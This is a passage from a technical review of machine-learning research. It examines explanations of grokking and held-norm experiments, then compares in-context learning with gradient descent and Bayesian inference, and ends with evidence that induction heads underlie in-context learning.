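These results suggest that the growth of the logits explains the delay, and that rounding explains why some networks never generalise. Rounding cannot be necessary for the delay, because networks with weight decay avoid the rounding and still generalise late.

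StableMax is also an imperfect test of rounding because it changes the loss function. Its gradient shrinks much more slowly as the network becomes confident, which might help even if arithmetic were exact. Switching to 64-bit numbers changes only the rounding, so it gives cleaner evidence, though its effect was smaller.

A further experiment suggests that the delay depends on how easily a network can memorise. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual input, which has a separate position for each number, with a random 14-digit binary code. Memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

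### Grokking without a shrinking norm

In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, the networks that grokked with a rising norm were trained with StableMax. Other researchers had seen rising norms too. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) cites Kumar and colleagues for a network that learned modular addition without weight decay while its norm increased. Golechha reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews outside the expected range of norms. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola, grokking occurred even with negative regularisation, which pushes the weights to grow.

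In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) asked whether training has to penalise the norm at all. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97 with three penalties. The first was the usual penalty on squared weights. The second penalised the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to zero. The third penalised the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices of low rank, meaning matrices made by combining a few patterns. All three produced grokking. With the penalty on absolute values, the networks generalised even though the weight norm rose.

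Notsawo and colleagues also proved a theorem about the delay. With a weak penalty, gradient descent first fits the training data while staying close to its starting point. The penalty then slowly moves the network among solutions that fit equally well. If the property it favours is one that leads to generalisation, the delay is proportional to

1 / (learning rate × penalty strength)

Doubling the strength of the penalty should then halve the delay, whichever property it favours, but it must favour the right one for the network to generalise. When the task was to recover a list of numbers that were mostly zero, a penalty on absolute values led to grokking. Penalising only the squares produced a sudden change in test error, but the network did not generalise. Deeper networks could solve the task with no penalty, because gradient descent in them already tends towards sparse solutions.

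Two networks with the same norm can also have different delays. Truong and colleagues describe an experiment by Minegishi and colleagues in which a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network of equal norm. The total norm also doesn't show whether weights in different parts of a network are changing in opposite directions. Merrill and colleagues studied sparse parity, a task in which a network is trained to determine whether a few relevant bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones. Around grokking, a small subnetwork's weights grew sharply while most of the others shrank, so the total norm could rise or fall depending on which change was larger.

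### Holding the norm fixed

To find out what the norm does in an ordinary grokking experiment, Truong and colleagues controlled it directly. They trained small networks on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks reached 90% test accuracy at a norm of about 55. This value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training varied from 30% to 65%, so it looked like a threshold.

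Truong and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting weights. Once a network had memorised its training pairs, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of the value at which it would have grokked freely. If grokking required one particular norm, networks held at any other norm should never have generalised. Instead, they grokked at all four norms tested, but much later at the higher ones. Between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15, the delay grew as

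T ∝ e^(7.4ρ)

The table gives the median number of steps before grokking over 16 random starts. The values in the prediction column come from applying the formula to the first measurement at the lower learning rate.

| Held norm (ρ) | Steps, learning rate 0.001 | Predicted steps | Steps, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | — | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 4,500 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 13,700 | 8,007 |
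| 1.30 | 27,925 | 41,700 | 16,893 |

No network grokked in the first 20,000 steps at ρ = 1.30 and the lower learning rate. Truong and colleagues had stopped training at that point in earlier work and concluded that a high norm prevented grokking.

Networks held at ρ = 1.00 took about as long to grok as unconstrained ones, so the constant rescaling did not itself cause the delay. When the researchers rescaled the norm only once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value, training soon restored it, and the median delay varied by a factor of only 1.2. Holding the norm fixed at different values across a narrower range changed the delay by a factor of 7.3.

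The experiment also separates the effect of weight decay from that of a falling norm. Weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices in the same proportion, and the rescaling immediately undoes this, so the networks whose norm was held fixed generalised without any further fall in norm.

One group of networks, held at ρ = 0.85 on the smallest task (addition modulo 31), memorised the pairs but did not grok in the time allowed. There may be a minimum norm below which a small network cannot easily form the solution. If so, Liu and colleagues would be right that the Goldilocks zone has a lower edge. The experiment found no upper edge, but it did not test norms above 1.30.

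### Checking the 19-fold effect

Truong and colleagues report that the norm changed the delay about 19-fold. This is the ratio of the highest and lowest figures at the lower learning rate, 27,925 / 1,492 ≈ 18.7. The exponential formula predicts a larger effect over the same range:

e^(7.4 × 0.45) ≈ 28

The two disagree because the range extends beyond the data used to fit the exponent. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the measured ratio is 9.0 and the formula gives 9.2. A finer set of measurements followed an exponential curve up to about 1.25, after which the delay grew more slowly. A few networks at 1.30 had not grokked when the main experiment ended, which slightly lowered that median. But when Truong and colleagues allowed 160,000 steps, every network grokked and the delay was still about 30% shorter than predicted. The measured 19-fold effect therefore includes a point where the proposed law no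 longer holds.

Truong and colleagues put the learning rate's effect on the delay at about twofold, but the effect varies with the norm. In the table, raising the learning rate eightfold shortens the delay 1.7-fold at the highest norm and 3.2-fold at ρ = 1.00. The norm still has more influence in these networks, changing the delay 29-fold at the higher learning rate.

But holding the norm fixed removes one of the learning rate's main effects in free training, which is to set how fast weight decay shrinks the weights. When Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold in networks whose norm was free to change, with stronger weight decay, the delay changed sevenfold, close to the tenfold change that the theorem of Notsawo and colleagues would suggest. The finding that the norm matters far more than the learning rate therefore applies to networks with a fixed norm.

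Truong and colleagues also argue that the long delays at high norms are not just an effect of weak regularisation, because they found no setting of weight decay that takes a free network to norms of 63 to 71. But their comparison only covered weight decay strengths from 1 to 8. Elsewhere in the paper, free networks with a strength of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the networks held at ρ = 1.15, so weak weight decay can reach at least the lower end of that range. Comparing the delays of these two groups would show whether holding the norm adds to the delay.

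### How far the reconciliation reaches

Truong and colleagues present their result as reconciling findings of a threshold norm with findings that the norm was not the cause. On their account, free networks grok near one norm because weight decay brings them there at its own rate, but they could have grokked at other norms. The evidence is good for small networks that learn modular addition. The exponent fell only from 7.9 to 7.1 across four moduli from 41 to 71. A small attention model followed the same kind of curve with an exponent of about 15, so raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 lengthened its delay about 100-fold.

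The attention model behaved this way only without layer normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size. With layer normalisation, multiplying the weights before that step by a constant barely changes the output. The total norm at grokking then varied between training settings, and holding any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by a factor of two at most. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which comes after the final normalisation, was still nearly constant at grokking. This suggests the norm matters mainly because it sets the size of the outputs. Nearly all modern language models use some form of normalisation, so the delay law cannot be applied to their total weight norm.

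The result also changed on sparse parity, even without normalisation. The norm at which networks grokked depended on the amount of training data, and keeping the norm high had the same effect as weakening the weight decay.

Truong and colleagues did not hold the norm fixed in any network trained on images or text, where Golechha had found counterexamples. They suggest that the norm stops controlling when grokking happens wherever it does not set the scale of the network's function. That could explain Golechha's results, but it remains a hypothesis until someone repeats the experiment on those tasks. So far, they have reconciled only the disagreement about modular addition in small, unnormalised networks.

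### Are the features late or only slow?

If the network is lazy until it groks, as Kumar and colleagues propose, its features should barely improve during the plateau. Chou and colleagues tested this on modular addition, sparse parity, and combining shuffles of five cards, using a transformer and a simpler network for each task. They divided each network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a last layer, or readout, which turns that representation into an answer.

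They measured how well the representation separates the classes by its critical dimension. When the representation is projected onto randomly chosen dimensions, the critical dimension is the smallest number of them at which a flat boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower value means better separation.

Critical dimension fell throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already gone through roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall for training examples and 5% to 50% for test examples. The direction in which the readout was learning suited the training examples much better than the test examples. This imbalance was typically largest during the plateau and faded as the network grokked. It was much smaller in networks that Chou and colleagues had trained in a way that prevented grokking.

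Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout quickly fits the training data while the encoder improves slowly. Their results refute the strict claim that feature learning starts only when test accuracy rises. The results count less against the looser claim that most useful feature learning comes late, because for some networks only 5% of the improvement on test examples came before the rise. The evidence is also mostly observational, and they did not slow down the readout alone to see whether the delay disappeared.

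Chou and colleagues applied the same measurements to the best-known example of grokking on images, from Liu and colleagues' *Omnigrok*. That example uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits and starts the network with unusually large weights. Their version multiplied the starting weights by six, and the representation got worse before test accuracy improved. A new linear classifier fitted to the representation became less accurate, and the critical dimension rose. Final test accuracy was only about 80%. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 digits, the delay and the other warning signs disappeared.

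Chou and colleagues call this case spurious grokking. It still meets the usual definition of grokking, since the network generalised long after fitting its training data. But the representation deteriorated during the plateau, whereas in the arithmetic tasks it improved. The success of the weight-norm account on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence about what causes the delay in modular addition. The comparison changed both the starting weights and the number of digits, so it cannot show which caused the deterioration.

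### Eleven explanations in one survey

Bertolotti and Cazzola started from 241 articles on grokking, kept 45 and added related work. They describe eleven explanations, four of which broadly match the accounts based on weight norm, competing circuits, lazy training and numerical errors. The table lists the other seven, each with a limitation that the survey reports.

| Explanation | Why generalisation comes late | Limitation |
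|---|---|---|
| Random search | The network drifts among solutions that fit the data until it happens on a general one | Hidden measures improve during the plateau, and running several copies at once does not save time |
| Slingshots | Sudden growth in the last layer's weights throws the network into a new region | Some networks grok without them |
| Falling complexity | The network slowly moves from complicated solutions to simpler ones | What drives this without explicit regularisation is unclear |
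| Maximum margin | Training slowly widens the gap between the classes | Grokking also occurs with loss functions that do not favour wide gaps |
| Unequal speeds | Test loss simply converges more slowly than training loss | The analysis covers only linear models |
| Detour states | Some training runs enter states that slow them down | Evidence does not support the proposed link to a sharp loss landscape |
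| Organised representation | The network first has to arrange its inputs in an orderly way | Some networks with an orderly arrangement do not generalise |

Three studies in the survey found weight decay necessary for generalisation, and eight did not. The conditions matter more than the count, because a network that needs weight decay with a small training set may not need it with a larger one. Twelve studies found that weight decay shortens the delay before generalisation.

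Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude that no single mechanism explains grokking and that several may act at different stages. Their survey is a useful overview of the field, but it does not cite Varma and colleagues, so it leaves out ungrokking. It also credits StableMax and the removal of gradients along the weights to Beck and colleagues, although Prieto and colleagues introduced both.

### Which claims of necessity have fallen

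Grokking does not require weight decay, a falling norm or one particular norm. It does not require a penalty on the norm either, since penalties on sparsity and rank also produce it. Weight decay is still a sufficient cause in many standard experiments, and a practical necessity in some of them, such as those that train networks on a small training set with an ordinary softmax.

Several seemingly rival accounts of the delay describe much the same change in different variables. In the ReLU networks without bias terms that Prieto and colleagues analyse, scaling the weights also scales the outputs. There, Liu and colleagues' large starting weight norm, Kumar and colleagues' large output constant and Prieto and colleagues' growing logits are closely related ways of describing a network whose outputs are too large. Such a network can fit its training data, or lower its loss further, without learning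 better features. Chou and colleagues note that scaling the output is mathematically equivalent to starting with a large norm. Leon suggests more generally that the accounts of grokking may describe one process at different levels.

Weight norm and output scale stop being interchangeable when a network's design breaks the link between weights and outputs. Layer normalisation breaks this link, and the total weight norm stopped being informative in the networks with layer normalisation that Truong and colleagues studied. Output scale is therefore the better candidate for a common cause, although they did not vary it separately from the norm.

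Circuit efficiency concerns how a network divides its weight norm between solutions, so it does not reduce to output scale. The fixed-norm experiment does not necessarily rule it out, since a network with a limited total norm can still lower its loss by shifting more of that norm to the more efficient circuit. Circuit efficiency also predicted ungrokking, which explanations based on output scale gave no clear reason to expect.

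## Comparing in-context learning with gradient descent and Bayesian inference

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, unlike a network that groks. The examples serve as training data, so researchers can give the same ones to a standard learning algorithm and compare the two sets of answers, including the mistakes. They have mostly compared the models with gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

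### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ, and the hidden rule is linear, y = w·x. A learner can search for w by gradient descent on the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step with learning rate η changes w by −(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the term w·xᵢ vanishes, so the new weights are (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

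(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention head does a very similar computation. It turns each earlier token into a key and a value and the current token into a query, then sums the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Standard attention passes the match scores through a softmax. Linear attention omits this step, so its output is Σ valueᵢ(keyᵢ·query). With keys xᵢ, values yᵢ and query x, multiplying this sum by η/N gives exactly the prediction above.

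Suppose two examples follow the rule y = 2a + b, where a and b are the entries of x. The first is (1, 0) with the answer 2, and the second is (1, 1) with the answer 3. The new input is (1, 2), so the right answer is 4. With η = 1, gradient descent moves the weights to ½[2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1)] = (2.5, 1.5) and predicts 2.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 5.5. The attention layer takes the dot product of the new input with each example input, which gives 1 and 3, and outputs ½[2 × 1 + 3 × 3] = 5.5.

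Other methods give different answers from the same two examples. Least squares finds the weights that minimize the total squared error, and ridge regression minimizes that error plus a penalty, λ times the squared size of the weights.

| Method | Weights | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (2.5, 1.5) | 5.5 |
| Two gradient steps | (1.75, 1) | 3.75 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | 3 |
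| Least squares | (2, 1) | 4 |

The construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). It needs each xᵢ and its yᵢ in the same token, but most prompts put them in separate tokens. An earlier attention layer can copy each pair into one token, an operation related to what induction heads do. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer models on separate tokens, the loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two, which is the expected result if the first layer only does the copying.

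### What small trained transformers do

To find out whether training produces this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples of a random linear rule. On 10,000 new rules, its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights worked equally well. The trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The match in weights and errors is much stronger evidence that training produces this solution than a match in accuracy would be.

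*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a reason for the match. It proves that one gradient step is the best a single layer of linear attention can do on this kind of task. A layer trained to be as accurate as possible should therefore learn to perform that step, though deeper networks may behave differently.

Models with two or more layers usually did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. To match a five-layer model, they had to tune ten additional numbers, which makes a close match less surprising. Restoring the softmax also weakened the match. A single softmax head could not equal one gradient step, though two heads came closer by cancelling out part of the softmax's effect.

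In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary transformers with up to 16 layers on similar problems with eight inputs. The method that best matched the models changed with depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close, while models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression and those with eight or more resembled least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of regression weights fit perfectly, and the large models agreed with the set with the smallest norm, which least squares chooses by convention.

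Adding noise to the answers gave a more informative test. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the Bayesian prediction is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². This value of λ best described the transformer for every combination of σ² and τ² that Akyürek and colleagues tried. They had therefore found evidence for the Bayesian account in large networks and weak evidence for gradient descent in the smallest.

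They also trained a second network to read quantities from a trained model's hidden states. It could recover the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ at about layer 7 and the least-squares weights at about layer 12. Gradient descent and ridge regression both use that sum, so the order in which the quantities appear is consistent with several algorithms.

### A faster method than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the layer-by-layer progress of a 12-layer transformer with the step-by-step progress of known algorithms. Each problem had 20 input variables and up to 40 examples. They fitted a new output layer to each layer's hidden states, then found the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors were most similar to that layer's.

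Their main alternative to gradient descent was an iterative form of Newton's method, which solves the regression by gradually inverting a matrix. For a single number s, the same method finds 1/s without dividing by repeatedly replacing a guess m with 2m − sm². Each step squares the relative error, so a guess that is 60% too low becomes 36% too low, then 13%, then 1.7%. Gradient descent removes only a roughly constant fraction of the error at each step.

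Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match this progress grew exponentially, with some layers equivalent to hundreds of steps. The gap widened when the inputs varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent then needed 2,000 steps, while the transformer's performance still closely matched 21 Newton iterations.

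This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Fu and colleagues do not claim that transformers use Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, followed the same trend. They cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, which found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge as fast. As with GD++, the gradient-descent account can accommodate Fu and colleagues' result only by broadening what counts as gradient descent.

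### Why a construction is not enough

Researchers have constructed transformer weights that implement many algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues did so for gradient descent and ridge regression, and *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) does so for ridge regression and least squares, with accuracy guarantees. Fu and colleagues proved that k + 8 layers are enough for k Newton iterations. Since transformers can implement all of these methods, the constructions give no reason to think that a trained transformer uses one rather than another. Von Oswald and colleagues had better evidence for the single layer because they compared their construction with trained weights.

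*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two claims. The first is that a transformer can simulate gradient descent if it has the right weights. The second is that language models do simulate it after ordinary training. Most of the evidence for the first claim came from models trained directly on prompts full of regression problems, whereas language models train on text, where such sequences are rare.

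Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed weights are far sparser than those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. This objection is weaker than the figure suggests because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only the products of certain matrices have to match the construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. Shen and colleagues' other objection, that the factor η/N requires the layer to adjust to the number of examples, also applies to the products.

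### Fine-tuning as a model of language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the gradient-descent account to real language models. They observed that without the softmax, an attention head's output for a query q is (W₀ + ΔW)q. W₀q is the output without the examples, and ΔW is the sum of the outer products of each example token's value and key vectors. Gradient descent on a linear layer changes its weights by a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of values. They concluded that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training of the model on the examples.

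The algebra shows that in-context learning and gradient descent are similar in form. In gradient descent, an error signal measures how wrong an output was, but the derivation doesn't require a language model's value vectors to measure this. The case for the gradient descent explanation therefore depends on the experiments.

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, once each and in the same order. Fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. On average, in-context learning corrected 86% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. It also tended to change the attention outputs in the same direction as fine-tuning,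 with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

The overlap in corrected mistakes is weak evidence, because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning therefore corrected at least three quarters of the original mistakes, so it would have shared many corrections with almost any other method.

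Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found problems with the similarity scores too. Dai and colleagues had normalised the attention outputs before subtracting them, and Deutch and colleagues calculated that two large, unrelated random changes can then score 0.25. They removed this step and added an untrained model with random weights as a control. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of attention outputs was 0.086 in the trained model and 0.088 in the untrained one. Since the untrained model can't learn in context, the score can't be measuring how in-context learning works. A corrected score for attention weights was higher on average for the trained model, at 0.22 against 0.15, but not on every dataset.

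Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on later ones. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer separately matched in-context learning better on most measures, raising the average score for attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17. These scores are still low, but they do not rule out a looser correspondence.

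### Order and output in LLaMA

Shen and colleagues tested whether in-context learning behaves like gradient descent by changing the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the loss over all examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. When they put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied considerably. This variation alone doesn't rule out Dai and colleagues' explanation, because their fine-tuning takes the examples one at a time, which makes order matter. But LLaMA was also more sensitive to order than two sequential methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

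Shen and colleagues then compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate, scoring 42% on the news task with eight examples and 69% with 512. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, which can cause overfitting, whereas Dai and colleagues used a single pass.

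These results are strong evidence against treating in-context learning as fine-tuning of the whole language model, but weaker evidence against the idea that LLaMA trains a small model inside itself. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of a middle or late layer, and this did not match in-context learning either, but testing every subset of the weights was impractical.

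### Inferring the task

The Bayesian account starts from what a model learns by reading text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that every document has a hidden concept that governs how it continues. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" points to the same concept, so the model continues the name Marie Curie with "Polish". In symbols,

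p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of concepts that make it likely. If a task was a thousand times rarer in training than its main rival, but each example is ten times more probable under it, three examples make the two equally likely and a fourth makes the rare task the favourite.

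A prompt that lists people's names and nationalities is unusual text, because biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the odd transitions obscure. They assumed that the model has learned the exact distribution of its training texts.

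They also built a small artificial language with hidden concepts. Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, both learned in context after training on it, and did better with more or longer examples. In-context learning depended on the training data containing the hidden concepts. Larger models learned better in context even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, a result the theory did not cover.

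### Random and reversed labels

If in-context learning is mostly recognising a known task, the labels in the examples may hardly matter, because the inputs and format already identify the task. But a learner that fits a rule to the examples should do badly when the labels are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set of options lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases.

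This supports task recognition over rule-fitting, but random labels, unlike reversed ones, leave some examples correct and do not consistently point to a different rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues labeled positive reviews as negative and vice versa. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest ones followed the reversed labels, and their accuracy against the true labels fell well below the 50% expected from guessing.

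Min and colleagues' result therefore does not extend to every kind of wrong label or to the strongest models. The Bayesian account can explain both findings if larger models assign reversed tasks a nonzero prior probability. But a Bayesian model with a freely chosen prior can explain almost any pattern of answers, so researchers need to fix the prior before the test.

### When models memorise tasks and when they generalise

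In small models, experimenters can fix the prior because they choose the training tasks. For example, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on noisy linear problems with eight inputs, using fixed pools of two to about a million tasks. A Bayesian learner that knew the pool would consider only the weight vectors in it, whereas ridge regression allows for any weight vector.

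With small pools, the transformers behaved like the first kind of learner and did poorly on new tasks. Once the pool held more than roughly 16,000 tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost optimally. This contradicts the assumption that a model uses the exact training distribution as its prior, which is why the word "non-Bayesian" appears in the title. The model's answers still matched those of a Bayesian whose prior covers all linear tasks.

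Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which prior a model will use. They call the two candidates the memorising and generalising predictors. In their simplest setting, a model predicts the colour of the next ball from an urn, given the previous draws. Suppose training included only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the prompt contains three reds and one blue. The memorising predictor assigns the first urn a much higher probability and gives red a probability of 84%. The generalising predictor allows for every possible urn and gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%.

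Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a choice between these predictors. In simplified form,

log odds of memorising = (advantage in fit × amount of training) − extra complexity

Memorising fits the training data better than generalising, but it becomes more complex with every task the model has to store. With few tasks, memorising is simple enough that the model soon does it. With very many tasks, memorising is much more complex and fits only slightly better, so the model generalises. In between, complexity matters more at first and fit matters more later, so a model can generalise early in training and then lose that ability.

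They trained transformers on the urn task, linear regression and a classification task, varying the number of tasks and the length of training. In all three settings, the models moved between the two predictors much as the formula predicts. With three fitted parameters, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions not used for fitting. It also correctly predicted that the time before a model switches from generalising to memorising rises more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

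This is a more demanding test than matching a finished model, because the theory had to predict when behaviour would change. But both candidates are Bayesian predictors, so the experiment does not test whether a non-Bayesian learner would do as well. It also does not show how the networks compute their answers, and all the networks were small and trained on artificial tasks.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

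Nobody knows a language model's prior, so a test of whether its in-context learning is Bayesian has to use a property that holds for any prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes chose the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). A Bayesian learner's current forecast equals the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is. Suppose a learner with a uniform prior has seen six heads in eight coin flips and gives heads a probability of 7/10. Another head would raise this to 8/11 and a tail would lower it to 7/11. The weighted average is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7, the same as the current forecast.

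Falck and colleagues gave language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, sequences of coin flips, normally distributed numbers and simple artificial medical records. They had the models continue the sequences and checked whether the forecasts drifted, which would violate the martingale property. They found such violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more examples as it would under Bayesian inference.

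The martingale property holds only if a learner treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Shen and colleagues found that order clearly affects language models. The documents in Xie and colleagues' theory are not exchangeable, and the models they trained were also sensitive to the order of examples. The martingale test therefore refutes the claim that language models treat examples in a prompt as a Bayesian statistician would treat repeated coin flips. The models could still be doing Bayesian inference under a prior in which order matters, but that is harder to test.

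Gupta, Corona and colleagues found more support for the Bayesian explanation in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). They asked language models to simulate biased coins and dice, with and without example outcomes in the prompt. Without examples, the models' probabilities were often badly wrong. With more examples, the probabilities broadly followed Bayesian updating, and most of the remaining error came from poor prior probabilities. This is compatible with Falck and colleagues' findings, because a model can roughly follow Bayes' rule and still fail an exact test of it.

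### Rivals or two descriptions?

In linear regression, Bayesian inference and gradient descent can describe the same model, with Bayesian inference giving the model's answer and gradient descent a way to reach it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, a model may learn "an optimizer, not only an estimator". Akyürek and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare predictions to identify what a model computes and examine its hidden states to study how.

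The two accounts are also connected through kernel regression, which predicts by averaging known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. The formula for one gradient step from zero is a sum of answers weighted by similarity. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from the hidden concepts of Xie and colleagues and arrives at a similar formula. In the 2026 review *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues prove that several ways of adapting to context are equivalent to kernel ridge regression if the features are fixed and the output is linear. Close agreement between a model's predictions and such a weighted average is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

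Some newer experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations either. Rød and colleagues gave small transformers examples of a linear function and then switched to a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were. Further quadratic examples improved the predictions, but by less and less. A learner that fits all the examples together by gradient descent would show this pattern, and so would a Bayesian learner that assumes each prompt contains only one function, as was the case in training.

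The two accounts make different predictions when the learner knows from training that the task comes from a short list. If training included only the weights (2, 1) and (−2, 1), a Bayesian learner can identify the correct weights from a single example, (1, 0) with the answer 2, and so predicts 4 for the input (1, 2). One gradient step from zero with η = 1 gives the weights (2, 0), which predict 2. Further steps don't change these weights, because they already fit the example. Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the Bayesian learner when the pool of training tasks was small. To explain those models, a gradient-descent account would also need a mechanism for storing the list of tasks and choosing from it.

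## Removing attention heads to find what in-context learning depends on

To find which parts of a model produce in-context learning, researchers disable attention heads and check whether the model still learns from its prompt. Comparing the model's answers with those of gradient descent or a Bayesian learner can show what the model computes, but not which parts compute it.

### How an induction head copies a continuation

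Suppose a text contains the tokens "Ada", "Byron", "wrote", "Ada", and the model has to predict the next one. Copying "Byron" takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Byron" now also records that the previous token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position whose previous token was "Ada". It finds "Byron" there and raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

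One ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because a head compares the current token only with what each earlier position contains. Before step 1, the position of "Byron" contains no information about "Ada".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might do most of the in-context learning in language models of any size. Their definition included heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. A large difference means the model predicts much better when it has more preceding text.

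This token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

Both changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn to combine layers at this point, which would make many other mechanisms possible. They therefore altered the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of a token and the one before it, which makes step 1 unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This result is better evidence than the timing alone, although the alteration might also help other mechanisms that use the previous token.

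The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. Results were less clear in small models that also had ordinary neuron layers, because in-context learning could come from heads and neurons working together. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they described the evidence there as correlational. But in the largest model they found heads that passed the test for copying random tokens and also performed more abstract tasks, such as attending to the word that a translation needed next.

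### Inserting a task into a prompt without examples

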